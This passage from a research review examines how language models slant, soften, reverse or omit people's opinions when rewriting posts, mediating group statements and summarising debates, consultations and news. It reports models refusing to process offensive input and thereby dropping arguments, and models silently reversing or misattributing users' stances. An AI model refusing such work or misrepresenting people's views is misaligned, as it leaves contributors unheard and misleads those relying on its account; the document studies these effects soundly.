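A model that refuses to process offensive input may leave a person's argument out of the draft along with the insult. Suppose a group is discussing whether to admit more refugees, and one member uses a slur for refugees and then writes that local families have waited nine years for council housing. If the model skips the whole paragraph, the opponents of admission lose their point about housing. In a discussion of policing, the same rule could remove a paragraph that insults officers before describing a beating in custody, and critics of the police would lose that account. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) reports that models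 asked to rewrite people's arguments and posts on contested topics refused in a small number of cases because of offensive content. The researchers excluded those cases from their analysis.

Softening is harder to notice because the member's contribution seems to survive. Suppose one member writes, "Disband the stop-and-search unit, it terrorizes our kids," and the draft says the group would like the unit to build more trust with young people. The subject remains, but the demand is gone, and the statement now implies that the unit will continue. A call for immediate deportation could similarly become support for an efficient asylum process. Whichever side had the harsher members would lose more. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) offers some indirect support. It compared reward models with the opinions of different social groups and found that the models matched people with more extreme political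 ideologies less closely than they matched several other groups. It did not test whether the models soften anyone's words.

Inclusive wording can change an argument as well as its tone. If a member writes that "illegal immigrants should not jump the queue" and the draft refers to "undocumented people seeking fair access to services", the draft omits the member's objection to law-breaking. That would disadvantage supporters of stricter immigration rules. "People who entered the country unlawfully" would be respectful and keep the point. The closest evidence comes from Graham and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model on 50 pieces of workplace advice that recast individual complaints as structural problems. They report ideological shifts beyond the workplace, but they did not study how such a model rewrites other people's opinions.

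Hedging could remove the conclusion of a group that has nearly reached agreement. Suppose four of five members want the police to stop using live facial recognition, but the draft says that there are strong arguments on both sides and that the group would welcome more discussion of safeguards. An inconclusive statement like this usually leaves current policy alone, so the police can keep using the cameras, and hedging would tend to disadvantage whichever side wants change. Researchers have measured the habit of hedging. Tam's post-trained model regularly listed several perspectives, and training on WildChat made answers on immigration more neutral, but neither experiment tested a model on a group that mostly agreed.

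A model may also give more weight to expert bodies than to the group's members. In a discussion of immigration, for example, a bricklayer and a cleaner might say that their pay fell when employers began hiring from abroad. The draft might instead cite official reviews that found little effect on average wages, and propose better enforcement of the minimum wage. The reviews may be right about the average and still reveal little about those two trades. Here the draft leaves out a point made by sceptics of immigration, but a draft that deferred to a police inspectorate could leave out points made by critics of the police. Fulay and colleagues showed that rewarding factual accuracy can come with a political tilt, but they did not test deference to institutions.

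No published study appears to have run the same mediator with different kinds of safety training and compared the drafts. The effects in these examples are therefore inferences, as is any claim that safety training as a whole favours one side. A practical experiment would be to build a second version of the Habermas Machine from ordinary chatbots, give both versions the same opinions and count which arguments were missing from each version's drafts.

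### One guideline in Grok's instructions

Developers also control a model through written instructions that the product sends with each request. The effects of these instructions are much easier to test than the effects of training because a researcher can remove one sentence and run the system again. Tsirtsis and colleagues did this with "Explain this post", a feature on the social network X that uses Grok to give readers context about other people's posts.

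They chose 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life, with no more than one from any account. They then reproduced the feature using X's published instructions and gave Grok access to web search and X search. They ran every post five times, and each response contained three claims, for a total of 1,170. GPT-5.4 classified each claim as pro-choice, neutral or pro-life.

When the post was pro-choice, 35 percent of Grok's claims supported its position and 10 percent opposed it. When the post was pro-life, most of the claims supported it and only 4 percent opposed it. The team estimated that Grok was about 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one (95 percent interval, 9 to 38 points), a gap they call the "support bias". The corresponding difference in how often Grok contradicted posts was much smaller, at 4 points, but still statistically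 significant.

X's instructions to Grok contained four guidelines on what makes a good response, which the team removed one at a time. The third was to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives" where needed. ("Based" is internet slang for unafraid to say something unpopular.) Including this guideline raised the support bias by 0.20, and without it neither kind of bias was statistically significant. None of the other three significantly increased both kinds of bias.

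This is unusually direct evidence that a developer's instruction can tilt what a model writes about other people's opinions. The guideline doesn't name a party or mention abortion. It may have worked against pro-choice claims because the model treated them as the mainstream narrative, but the audit did not test that explanation. An instruction to follow mainstream expert opinion could conceivably have the opposite effect.

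The audit covers only one topic and one version of Grok, and it relies on another language model to classify the claims. It found no significant bias without the third guideline, but it may have missed one because 78 posts is a fairly small sample. Explaining one post to a reader is also a different task from writing a statement for a group. But a mediator runs on similar instructions, and its operator could use the same method to check them.

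Adding an opposite instruction may not reliably correct a slant. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) told seven models to answer a political test as people with particular ideologies. Right-authoritarian instructions moved all seven in the intended direction. Left-libertarian instructions had less predictable effects, and three of the four smallest models moved the wrong way on economic questions. An operator who found a slant would need to test the correction as well as the original instruction.

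### Neutrality tests and the federal order

Developers have responded to concerns about political bias with their own tests. In October 2025, OpenAI published one that grades ChatGPT's replies for faults such as covering one side of an issue more fully or refusing one side's requests. Anthropic followed soon after with a paired test, and the developer of Palmyra x6 reported a similar one in 2026.

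These tests examine how a model responds to one user at a time. None gives the model several people's opinions and checks what remains of them in a common statement. A safety norm that treats matched requests equally can still affect the sides of a group unequally. For example, a model that softened every harsh claim could do well on a paired test, where each side's request is equally harsh. But in a real group, most of the harsh claims might come from one side, and the model would then soften that side's views more.

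President Trump's 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, set two principles for language models that the federal government adopts. *ConsistencyAI* (Banyas, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) summarizes them as truth-seeking, which requires truthful answers to requests for factual information or analysis, and ideological neutrality, which is meant to stop models from manipulating responses "in favor of ideological dogmas". In December 2025 guidance, the White House budget office told agencies to include the principles in their contracts for language models. The order would apply to a mediator that a federal agency bought, but not to state or local projects such as Engaged California.

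Truthfulness and political neutrality may be hard to achieve together. Fulay and colleagues trained reward models to prefer true statements and found that most of them also preferred left-leaning statements. A developer could train a model in good faith to be truthful and produce one that seems politically biased.

Mediation adds a further difficulty because a mediator has to report what people think, and some of them will be wrong. If a member writes that asylum seekers commit most of the crime in town, and police figures show otherwise, the mediator could repeat the claim and attribute a falsehood to the group. It could correct the claim and add something that nobody in the group had said. Or it could leave the claim out, and might then also lose the member's worry about crime. The principles were written for a model that answers a user's questions, so they do not settle which of these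 a neutral mediator should do.

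## How a lean enters text written on other people's behalf

In the simplest version of a mediator's task, a model rewrites one person's opinion with instructions to keep the meaning. If models change the opinion even then, a mediator that merges several people's opinions into one statement probably changes them too.

### Rewriting posts on 13 topics

Tsirtsis and colleagues, who traced Grok's slant on abortion to one line of its instructions, also ran this simpler test with nine models from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families. Eight were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the ninth was OpenAI's proprietary gpt-5.6-luna.

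The human texts came from two public collections in which each text was already labeled by stance. One contains Twitter posts about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. The other contains single sentences from the web about abortion, cloning, the death penalty, gun control, marijuana legalization, the minimum wage, nuclear energy and school uniforms. Together they cover 13 topics, since abortion appears in both. The models had to improve the Twitter posts and turn the web sentences into new posts.

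Every request came with an instruction to make the post clear and concise while "keeping the user's voice and meaning". The request had three wordings, including "Improve the following post" and "Make the following post more engaging". Each model answered each wording five times, producing 15 rewrites of each human text.

The team gave every text a stance score between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour) using embedding models, which turn a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each topic, the team averaged the lists for the human texts in favour, and separately for those against. A text scores close to 1 if its list is much more like the average for texts in favour than the average for texts against. To get the final score, the team combined five embedding models, giving more weight to the ones that best matched the human labels on a test sample.

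The slant of a rewrite is its score minus the original's score. For example, a post by a Twitter user who wrote that wanting a better world for everyone "makes me ugly", and added a feminist hashtag, scored 0.704. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote the bitter joke as a declaration of pride in which the writer is "unapologetically beautiful", and this version scored 0.965. The slant is 0.965 − 0.704, or +0.261 toward feminism.

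One result like this does not show a lean, because the model might strengthen every opinion it rewrites. The team therefore used equal numbers of posts from each side and averaged the results. The invented figures below show why that helps.

| What the model does | Supporter's post (originally 0.70) | Opponent's post (originally 0.30) | Average slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthens both | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
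| Softens both | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Favours the supporter | 0.90 | 0.45 | +0.175 |

### Which way the rewrites moved

Gemma 3 12B had a statistically significant slant on all six Twitter topics. It moved posts toward the "in favour" side on five topics and against the sixth, atheism. Results were similar for the other models and for the web sentences, although a few combinations of model and topic showed no significant slant.

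These averages exclude rewrites that reversed the original's position, because users would be unlikely to publish a post that contradicted their view. Such reversals matter more for a mediator, since members do not usually approve the model's wording of their contributions. The team reports these reversals separately, and the table gives their rates for two of the models.

| Topic | Gemma 3 12B: for → against | Gemma 3 12B: against → for | gpt-5.6-luna: for → against | gpt-5.6-luna: against → for |
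|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 0% | 61% | 1% | 19% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 6% | 57% | 1% | 15% |
| Gun control | 0% | 32% | 1% | 21% |
| Death penalty | 22% | 0% | 11% | 2% |
| Atheism | 19% | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Hillary Clinton | 1% | 12% | 1% | 2% |
| Donald Trump | 8% | 8% | 3% | 4% |

OpenAI's model reversed far fewer posts, but on the first four topics its reversals mostly went the same way as Gemma's. Some reversals were plain misreadings. One user mocked a warning about ice cracking in summer and added a climate hoax tag. Ministral 3 8B took the mock alarm literally and replaced the tag with a call for climate action, which raised the score from 0.207 to 0.974.

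The results on feminism, climate, gun control and the death penalty fit the left-of-centre lean that chatbots usually show on questionnaires. But Gemma also made posts more favourable to both Clinton and Trump, which a left-wing lean cannot explain. One possible explanation is that the model makes posts more positive when it is meant to improve them. This would tend to turn criticism into praise, which would disadvantage whichever side is objecting to something.

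### Why a model's stated opinion is a poor guide

The team also had the models state their own opinions by completing the sentence "Regarding [topic], I believe that". Models from different families had largely similar opinions and slants. Across all combinations of model and topic, the correlation between stated opinion and slant was 0.41, which means stated opinions account for about 17% of the variation in slant.

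The models gave favorable answers about atheism when asked, but their rewrites tended to move people's posts against it. One user argued that because miracles are impossible, God is too. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote this as a suggestion that calling miracles impossible limits God's power, and the score fell from 0.838 to 0.171. The model may simply have used inspirational language, which tends to be religious in a post about God, but the team did not test this.

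An opinion test could therefore mislead someone choosing a model for a mediator. On atheism, it would predict a slant in the wrong direction, and on other topics it would indicate the size of the slant only roughly.

### How far to trust the scores

No human readers checked the stance scores. The scoring system agreed with the human labels on 87 percent of the Twitter posts and 90 percent of the web sentences, but on only 82 percent of the posts about feminism. The team used only originals that the system had classified correctly but could not filter the rewrites this way, so some apparent reversals are probably scoring errors. But random errors would affect both sides and could not produce rates as unequal as 61 percent and less than 1 percent.

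More worrying, the scores may respond to vocabulary instead of opinion. One post in the atheism set just lists biblical commandments. It scored 0.242, and Ministral's version, with emojis and a line about God's law, scored 0.065, though neither version mentions atheism. Similarly, cheerful wording might raise a post's score on feminism without changing the opinion it expresses.

To check that they were measuring something political, the researchers added a sentence to Gemma 3 12B's instructions, ranging from "You strongly support conservative views" to the liberal equivalent. As expected, more liberal instructions increased the slant in favour of Clinton and reduced it for Trump, while conservative ones weakened and eventually reversed the slant in favour of abortion. The scores therefore seem to track political content. But this check would not reveal a constant error, such as scoring all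 polished text a little too high, so the direction of the slant is better established than its exact size.

Most of the models were small, and gpt-5.6-luna's lower reversal rates suggest that more capable models may preserve opinions better. The Twitter posts are about a decade old. Many are so short and sarcastic that a model has to guess what they mean, which is less of a problem with the longer paragraphs that people gave the Habermas Machine.

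The problem also occurs in longer texts. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students had revised their drafts after expert feedback, and three models revised the same drafts with the same feedback. The models' changes were larger than the students' and went in a common direction, while the students' varied. This happened even when the models were told to correct only the grammar. The examples suggest that the models' changes favoured the technology. One student had written that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku's grammar edit changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and that America would be unready only until it could introduce the cars efficiently.

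More reassuringly, *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) found that models kept the core content when they polished and rewrote text, although the variation in writing complexity fell by 21 to 50 percent across more than 880,000 texts. The findings may be compatible, because a rewrite can keep the subject and most of the points while changing how firmly the author holds them. Claude Haiku's version of the student's paragraph, for example, is still about whether America is ready.

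### The stance a model takes by default

A model that rewrites someone's text usually has to add some material that the original did not supply. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2026) measured what models write about an issue when nobody tells them which side to take. They collected 212 political issues and 3,916 writing requests from real conversations with chatbots. They then combined each request with a neutral, a positive and a negative wording of each issue, which gave 2.49 million prompts. They tested ten models on a sample of 636,000 prompts and used another model to classify each response on a five-point scale from wholly in favour to wholly against.

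The team counted a model as having a default stance on an issue when at least half of its responses fell into the same category, which could be neutral. Every model had a default on at least 70 percent of the issues. GPT-4o-mini had one on 180 of the 212 and took a side on 111 of those. Some of these defaults are uncontroversial, such as opposition to domestic violence. But GPT-4o-mini also consistently wrote in favour of gender-inclusive language and cutting carbon emissions, both of which divide Americans.

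The defaults were nearly identical across models. The clearest exceptions were on Chinese politics, where the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek were more favourable to China's political system. On 20 issues, the team could compare the models with American voters who had used the website iSideWith. The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 of them. On a scale from −1 to 1, their average distance was 0.27 from Democrats and 0.77 from Republicans. These voters chose to take part, so they may not be typical, and the study cannot establish what caused the lean.

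Models mostly took the side they were told to take, but often included points for the other side. When the prompt called for a positive text, GPT-4o-mini's responses were consistently positive on 167 issues, but on 77 of those they usually mentioned drawbacks as well. When the prompt called for a negative text, its responses were consistently negative but usually mentioned benefits on 86 issues. The more often the models wrote wholly positive texts about an issue by default, the less often they wrote wholly negative ones on request (correlation −0.58). A group member who disagrees with a model's default position might therefore get a more qualified version of their opinion than a member who agrees with it.

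A model that is neutral by default may still edit with a slant. GPT-4o-mini rarely took a side on the ethics of abortion. But in a study by Tsirtsis and colleagues, gpt-5.6-luna turned arguments about abortion into posts and reversed the stance of 19 percent of the arguments against abortion, compared with 2 percent of those in favour. These are different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

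### Why writers let the changes through

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice when a model changes their opinion in text it writes for them. They ran a series of studies with 2,939 writers in Britain. In the main study, 1,501 participants each responded to three political propositions from a pool balanced between left and right. For each proposition, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote a paragraph from one of these inputs, and the participant edited it until it reflected their opinion.

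Writers edited only 23 percent of the AI paragraphs, and they preferred the AI version to their own in 63 percent of cases. In about half of those cases, they said the AI version reflected their opinion better.

About 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written some of them. The AI paragraphs made the writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale, as well as more optimistic, less angry and better educated. Writers whose own paragraphs had sounded relatively unconfident gained 18 points in apparent confidence, while those who already sounded confident gained fewer than three.

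When the researchers compared readers' impressions of the writers with what the writers said about themselves, the impressions were less accurate with AI. This suggests that the AI paragraphs did not convey the writers' real views better than the writers could. Most writers also said they did not want AI to make them seem more extreme.

This study measured how far a writer seemed to be from the middle, on either side, so it is not evidence of political slant. Its result is closer to the model in the invented table that strengthens both sides. The effect was smaller when the writer supplied more. Across 20 traits, readers' ratings shifted by an average of 10.5 points when the model had only the agreement rating and 10.2 when it had the list of reasons. When the model had the full paragraph, the shift was 6.0 points when asked to "improve" it and 4.8 when asked to "rewrite" it.

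Warning writers that AI could make them seem more extreme did not lead them to edit more. Telling the model to preserve the writer's stance reduced the added extremity from 7.4 points to 6.2, which was not statistically significant. It worked better to have the model write several versions and have software choose the one whose predicted stance was closest to that of the writer's own text. This cut the added extremity to 3.4 points, but writers preferred the AI version in 49 percent of cases, down from 59 percent. The Habermas Machine also chooses among several drafts, but it chooses by predicted approval, and in this study writers were less likely to prefer the AI text when it was selected to match their stance.

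In two further experiments, readers trusted AI-assisted writers more with real money, and AI paragraphs changed readers' minds slightly more than human ones. Both effects were larger where AI had changed readers' impressions most. AI paragraphs moved readers 2.9 points further than the human originals on those texts, but had no significant advantage on the least altered texts. Writing quality may partly explain this, because AI changed impressions most when the original writing was weak.

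Abdulhai and colleagues found that heavy chatbot use seemed to go with more neutral writing rather than more extreme writing. They asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to a chatbot. Essays by people who relied on it heavily were neutral 69 percent more often than essays by people without it. The heavy users chose to rely on it, so they may have differed from the others to begin with. They said their essays were less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as the others were.

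The amount of direction the model received could explain the difference. The British writers always supplied a position, and the models made it more emphatic. Some of the American heavy users asked the chatbot to write the whole essay, which left it free to cover both sides. A mediator receives firm positions that conflict, so neither experiment shows whether it would tend to sharpen or blur them.

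### When the text belongs to a group

Writers in the single-author experiments had an unusually good chance to catch a change, because they knew what they had meant and could compare the two versions. They could also correct the new version, but most left it alone. If a statement from the Habermas Machine misrepresents one member's opinion, only that member can notice. The others have not read the member's original paragraph and will probably take the statement as a fair account of their opinion.

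Even the member whose demand was weakened may not recognize the change as an error. A group statement is supposed to differ from what any one person wrote, so the weaker version can look like a reasonable compromise. The member would need to see what the others wrote to know whether anyone had asked for it.

Some of the practical findings should apply to mediators too. A mediator that works from full paragraphs probably has less room to invent than one that works from ratings or brief notes. An instruction to preserve everyone's meaning is worth including, but the British and Twitter experiments give little reason to rely on it.

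Measuring slant is also harder for a group. With one author, the rewrite should score the same as the original text. But suppose five members' opinions on a proposal score 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7. The average is 0.5, but the three supporters average about 0.67. A group statement that scores 0.65 could be slanted toward the proposal, or it could accurately report what most members think. To tell which, anyone checking the statement has to look at whose points it includes as well as its score.

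## What AI summaries of debates and consultations leave out

A summary can misrepresent people by changing their stance, for example by turning an objection into a request. It can also report each person's view correctly but mention fewer people from one side. Coverage is the share of submitted opinions, overall or from one side, that a summary includes. A gap in coverage is harder to spot than a changed stance, which anyone can catch by comparing a sentence with the comment behind it, because every sentence in the summary may be true.

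### Ten comments about a high street

In an invented example, a council asks ten residents whether it should close the high street to cars. Seven say no and three say yes. A language model writes this summary: "Residents said that closing the street would bring cleaner air, safer crossings and room for café tables. Some raised concerns about deliveries and about traffic on nearby streets."

| | Comment | Side | In the summary? |
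|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | My shop depends on customers who drive | Against | No |
| 2 | Vans couldn't deliver in the morning | Against | Yes |
| 3 | I'm disabled and can't walk from the car park | Against | No |
| 4 | Drivers would use my street instead | Against | Yes |
| 5 | My bus would have to take a longer route | Against | No |
| 6 | The council hasn't told us the cost | Against | No |
| 7 | My parents need lifts to the doctor | Against | No |
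| 8 | The air would be cleaner | For | Yes |
| 9 | Children could cross safely | For | Yes |
| 10 | Cafés could put tables outside | For | Yes |

Both sentences are accurate, but the summary covers all of the supporters' comments and only two of the opponents' seven, or 29 percent. A councillor who read nothing else would probably think that most residents liked the idea. Adding the five missing comments would bring coverage to 100 percent on both sides, but a summary that said "some" and "others" would still not show that opponents outnumbered supporters by more than two to one unless it also gave the numbers.

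The summary would change the shopkeeper's stance if it described traders as wanting better parking near the closed street, because that would turn an objection to the closure into a condition for accepting it.

### Unusual opinions in DeliberationBank

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduces DeliberationBank, a collection of opinions and ratings for testing summaries. The researchers asked ten questions, such as whether the United States should accept more refugees and how people would change the tipping system. They recruited 300 Americans to answer each question, collecting 3,000 written opinions in total. Five models summarized samples of these. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion and then evaluated a summary on four measures: how far it reflected their own perspective (representativeness), how much useful information it gave (informativeness), whether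 it presented a balanced view of the issue (neutrality), and whether they would want policymakers to use it (policy approval).

The team trained a small model called DeliberationJudge to predict these ratings, then used it to score summaries by 18 models on a scale from 0 to 1. Overall scores were close, from 0.62 for GPT-5 Mini to 0.55 for the smallest version of Qwen3. Scores rose as the models received more opinions, up to about 100, and then levelled off.

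To study minority opinions, the researchers collected 1,000 new responses on each of two topics, tariffs and how AI had changed people's lives. They identified minorities in two ways. Some participants said their opinion differed from that of most Americans, and software separately picked out responses whose content was unlike others on the same side or theme. Both groups scored lower on representativeness than everyone else. The gap for self-described minorities was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI, while the gap for opinions picked by the software was 0.03 and 0.04. Across all ten original questions, the software's picks scored about 0.036 lower on average, compared with 0.001 for opinions chosen at random, and all 18 models showed the gap.

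This is good evidence that summaries underrepresent unusual opinions, but it does not show that they underrepresent the smaller side in a dispute. The two groups of minorities overlapped by less than 10 percent, and some people who felt outnumbered were unsure what they thought. The software's picks included a claim that tariffs help by restarting conversations about race, and a comment about using AI to brew kombucha. A summary of a thousand comments can reasonably omit the kombucha comment, but losing a rare reason for a common position matters more. In the high street example, only one resident mentioned disability, but the council may need to know about that more than anything else. Part of the gap could also come from DeliberationJudge, if it is worse at recognizing unusual opinions that a summary includes.

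The study's detailed results do not support the order bias that its introduction lists among the findings. The team checked GPT-5 Mini and a mid-sized Qwen3 model on lists of 500 and 1,000 comments, and found no consistent advantage for comments at the beginning, middle or end. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) nonetheless cites the study as evidence that comment order affects a summary.

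### Who disappears from a parliamentary debate

The order of speeches mattered a great deal in a study of European Parliament debates. For *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five models summarize 50 debates from 2005 and 2006, containing 1,242 speeches in total. They chose that period because the Parliament later stopped publishing official translations of its debates.

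Standard scoring methods compare a whole summary with a whole text, so they can miss a serious error about one person. For example, when a summary of a short debate about office spending on doughnuts swapped the positions of the speakers for and against, a standard score fell only from 0.79 to 0.72. The researchers therefore gave another model the summary alone, asked it to reconstruct what each speaker had said, and compared each reconstruction with the original speech. With this method, the same swap lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.50. Three experts checked a sample of the reconstructions and judged 96 percent of them accurate.

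The summaries generally represented speakers in the middle of a debate worst. The two Claude models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, favoured people who spoke early. The smaller models, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, favoured those who spoke at the end and left out many in the middle entirely. GPT-5 showed the least bias towards particular speaking positions. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention made no significant difference to this bias.

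Hierarchical summarizing worked better. The model first summarizes each speech separately under fixed headings, such as position, arguments and proposals, and then combines the results. A deeper version merges the material under each heading across speeches before writing the final text. It reduced the order effect in every model, though partly by lowering the scores of speakers who had been doing well. For Claude Sonnet 4, the study's regression implies that the deeper version raised a middle speaker's expected score from 0.17 to 0.26 but lowered the first speaker's from 0.46 to 0.38.

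These results may differ from DeliberationBank's because the material is different. If a model skips a short comment in the middle of a long list, someone else has probably made the same point. Parliamentary speeches are longer, and the researchers gave a summary credit for content only when it named the right speaker. A consultation with long submissions from named organizations is more like the parliamentary debates, so officials running one should probably not rely on DeliberationBank's reassuring result.

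Language had a smaller effect than speaking order. Summaries were less faithful to speeches given in languages with fewer Wikipedia articles, which the researchers used as a rough guide to how much training text a language has. This was true even when the models worked from the Parliament's official English translations, so the models' weakness in those languages cannot be the whole explanation. The translations may have lost some meaning, or the scoring software may handle those languages less well.

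Both Claude models also covered left-of-centre speakers more fully than others. Phi-4 did too, but this became measurable only after hierarchical summarizing had reduced the number of people it ignored. The summaries did not show a comparable tendency to misreport those speakers' opponents. Hierarchical summarizing did not remove the gap in coverage, so a mediator that processes each contribution separately could still favour one side.

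The models' political lean is one possible cause, but the party comparison controlled only for speaking order. If left-of-centre members gave shorter speeches or made more concrete proposals, any summary might include more of what they said. Comparing the AI summaries with human summaries of the same debates would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Three news audits that seem to conflict

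Researchers have studied political slant more in news summaries than in consultation summaries, and their results differ. *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral* (Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh, 2024) reported a tilt toward the Democrats in models that are now several generations old. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026) found that the direction of the slant depended on the model. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) found that summaries mostly moved toward neutral.

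| | Input | Baseline | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vijay and colleagues | One article at a time, on five divisive issues | The same model's deliberately partisan summaries | Classifiers trained on the summaries |
| Huang and colleagues | Several articles on one event, balanced between left, centre and right | One third of the summary for each | A classifier trained on news articles |
| Xia and colleagues | One article at a time, from 15 American outlets | The original article | GPT-5.2 |

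Vijay and colleagues had each model write an ordinary, a pro-Democratic and a pro-Republican summary of every article. They then trained classifiers to tell the ordinary summaries from the partisan ones. On average, the classifiers did 2.8 percentage points worse with the pro-Democratic summaries than with the pro-Republican ones, which suggested that the ordinary summaries leaned Democratic. The largest gap was 9.5 points, for Google's PaLM 2 on gun control, while Vicuna's average gap was almost zero.

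This method does not compare a summary's politics with the article's. If the articles leaned toward the Democrats, faithful summaries would too. The models may also have written more exaggerated pro-Republican summaries, which would be easier for a classifier to recognize even if the ordinary summaries were neutral.

Huang and colleagues avoided the first problem by giving 13 models equal numbers of articles from left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets. For Gemma 3 27B, the classifier labelled 66 percent of the summary content as right-leaning and 25 percent as left-leaning. For the smallest Qwen2.5 model, it labelled 39 percent as right-leaning and 54 percent as left-leaning. The largest Qwen2.5 model leaned right, so slant varied with size as well as model family. Ten of the 13 models produced more right-leaning than left-leaning content, contrary to what their usual questionnaire results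 would predict.

All 13 models seemed to underrepresent the centre, which made up 4 to 22 percent of the content. However, the one-third baseline assumes that the classifier would also divide the original articles equally. The researchers labelled articles by publisher rather than by content, and an article from a centrist outlet may mostly quote partisans.

Xia and colleagues compared each summary with the article it summarized, which is a better baseline. They collected 41,331 summaries of 13,777 political articles from the built-in tools of Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's browser, Comet. About 28 percent of left-leaning articles and 33 percent of right-leaning ones had summaries that were less biased than the article, and 95 percent of neutral articles had neutral summaries.

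The softening was uneven. Averaged across the browsers, 41 percent of articles favourable to Republicans received a more neutral summary, compared with 23 percent of those critical of them. For Democrats, the figures were 35 and 33 percent. After reading a small sample, the researchers suggest that praise often lies in an article's framing, which a summary can easily drop, while criticism is often the article's main content. They also note that criticism of Democrats often appears as a side point in articles that praise Republicans.

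This explanation seems less adequate for Edge, which softened 53 percent of the pro-Republican articles. Edge described its own summary as "neutral" for 6.6 percent of pro-Republican articles but only 1.9 percent of pro-Democratic ones. The original articles included about five critical of Republicans for every favourable one. That ratio stayed near five to one in the summaries from Chrome and Comet, but rose to about seven to one in those from Edge. A collection can therefore become more one-sided even as individual texts in it become more neutral.

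The three audits' main findings conflict less than they appear to, because the audits measured different things. A consultation summary has to combine sources that disagree, as in the study by Huang and colleagues, but the best baseline for judging it is the input texts, which Xia and colleagues used. The European Parliament study has both disagreeing sources and this baseline, so it is more relevant to mediators than any of the news audits.

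### When the judge is also a model

All three news audits relied on software to decide what counts as left or right, and that software may itself be slanted. Deas and McKeown (2024), in *Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives*, found signs of this. They gave models a mix of left-wing and right-wing opinion pieces and asked for a one-sentence summary of each side. Two scoring tools built on language models generally rated the left-wing summaries higher, and two others generally rated the right-wing ones higher. A simpler method that counts shared words found few differences. For GPT-4o, one of the tools gave the right-wing summaries 51.8 out of 100 for faithfulness and the left-wing ones 41.0, so a researcher who used that tool alone might conclude that GPT-4o misrepresents the left.

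Deas and McKeown also tested automatic measures of whether a summary captured each side's stance, its target and the strength of its views. None agreed with human ratings much better than chance. General-purpose chatbots did somewhat better as judges of the DeliberationBank summaries, but their correlation with human ratings never exceeded 0.4. DeliberationJudge's correlation was about 0.48, which is still moderate.

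Comparing a text before and after summarizing partly protects against bias in the judge, GPT-5.2. If it rates all political writing slightly too far to the left, the error should affect the article and the summary alike and mostly cancel out. An error would remain if the judge treated the plain style of a summary as a sign of neutrality. Xia and colleagues checked the judge against human ratings of 25 articles and their 75 summaries, and it was right about ideological bias 80 percent of the time. That is probably accurate enough to support the finding that summaries generally move toward neutral, because the shift is large, but it is weaker support for small differences between parties.

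### When a neutral summary is wrong

Removing a reporter's slant from a news article may help the reader, but readers of a consultation summary want to know the contributors' opinions. If seven of ten residents firmly oppose closing the high street, the summary "residents expressed a range of views" is neutral in tone but misleading about the result. A good summary would report in neutral language how many residents opposed the closure and how strongly.

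Summaries can easily lose how strongly people feel. The browsers toned down anger in 56 percent of the articles that expressed it, and Edge did so in 73 percent. Xia and colleagues point out that emotional language can convey how urgent or important something is. A council should know whether residents mildly dislike a plan or are furious about it, even if it doesn't need to repeat their insults.

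Some fairness measures would favour the misleading version. DeliberationBank's neutrality question is whether a summary gives a balanced view of the issue, so an accurate summary of a lopsided consultation could score badly. Huang and colleagues use one measure that favours equal space for each side and another that favours space in proportion to the input. For the high street, the first would favour giving each side half the summary, and the second would favour giving the opponents 70 percent. A summary cannot do both, and the researchers report a trade-off between the two measures in their results.

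Whether a summary should give each side equal space or space in proportion to its support depends on how the council will use it. Equal space makes sense if councillors want to understand the arguments, because a reason can be good even if few people give it. Proportional space makes sense if they want to know what respondents think. But the counts do not show what the whole town thinks, because people choose whether to respond and a campaign can send in thousands of similar responses. The safest format is probably to give the count for each side and then list the reasons separately, including the rare ones.

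Asking a model to be fair can also make it leave more out of a summary. Huang and colleagues tried four prompts meant to reduce political bias. Some improved the balance between left and right, but in all three model families the summaries then mentioned fewer of the people, places and organizations in the articles. In a consultation, a similar instruction might produce a balanced summary that leaves out which groups raised which problems.

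Summaries that combine several people's views can also change who said what. Xia and colleagues examined 19 summary sentences that contradicted the source articles and found that 11 attributed something to the wrong person. This often happened when the tool merged two statements into one. If a nurse asks for stricter licensing and a salon owner asks for cheaper training, the summary might wrongly present them as agreeing on both demands.

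### Testing Consult on a real consultation

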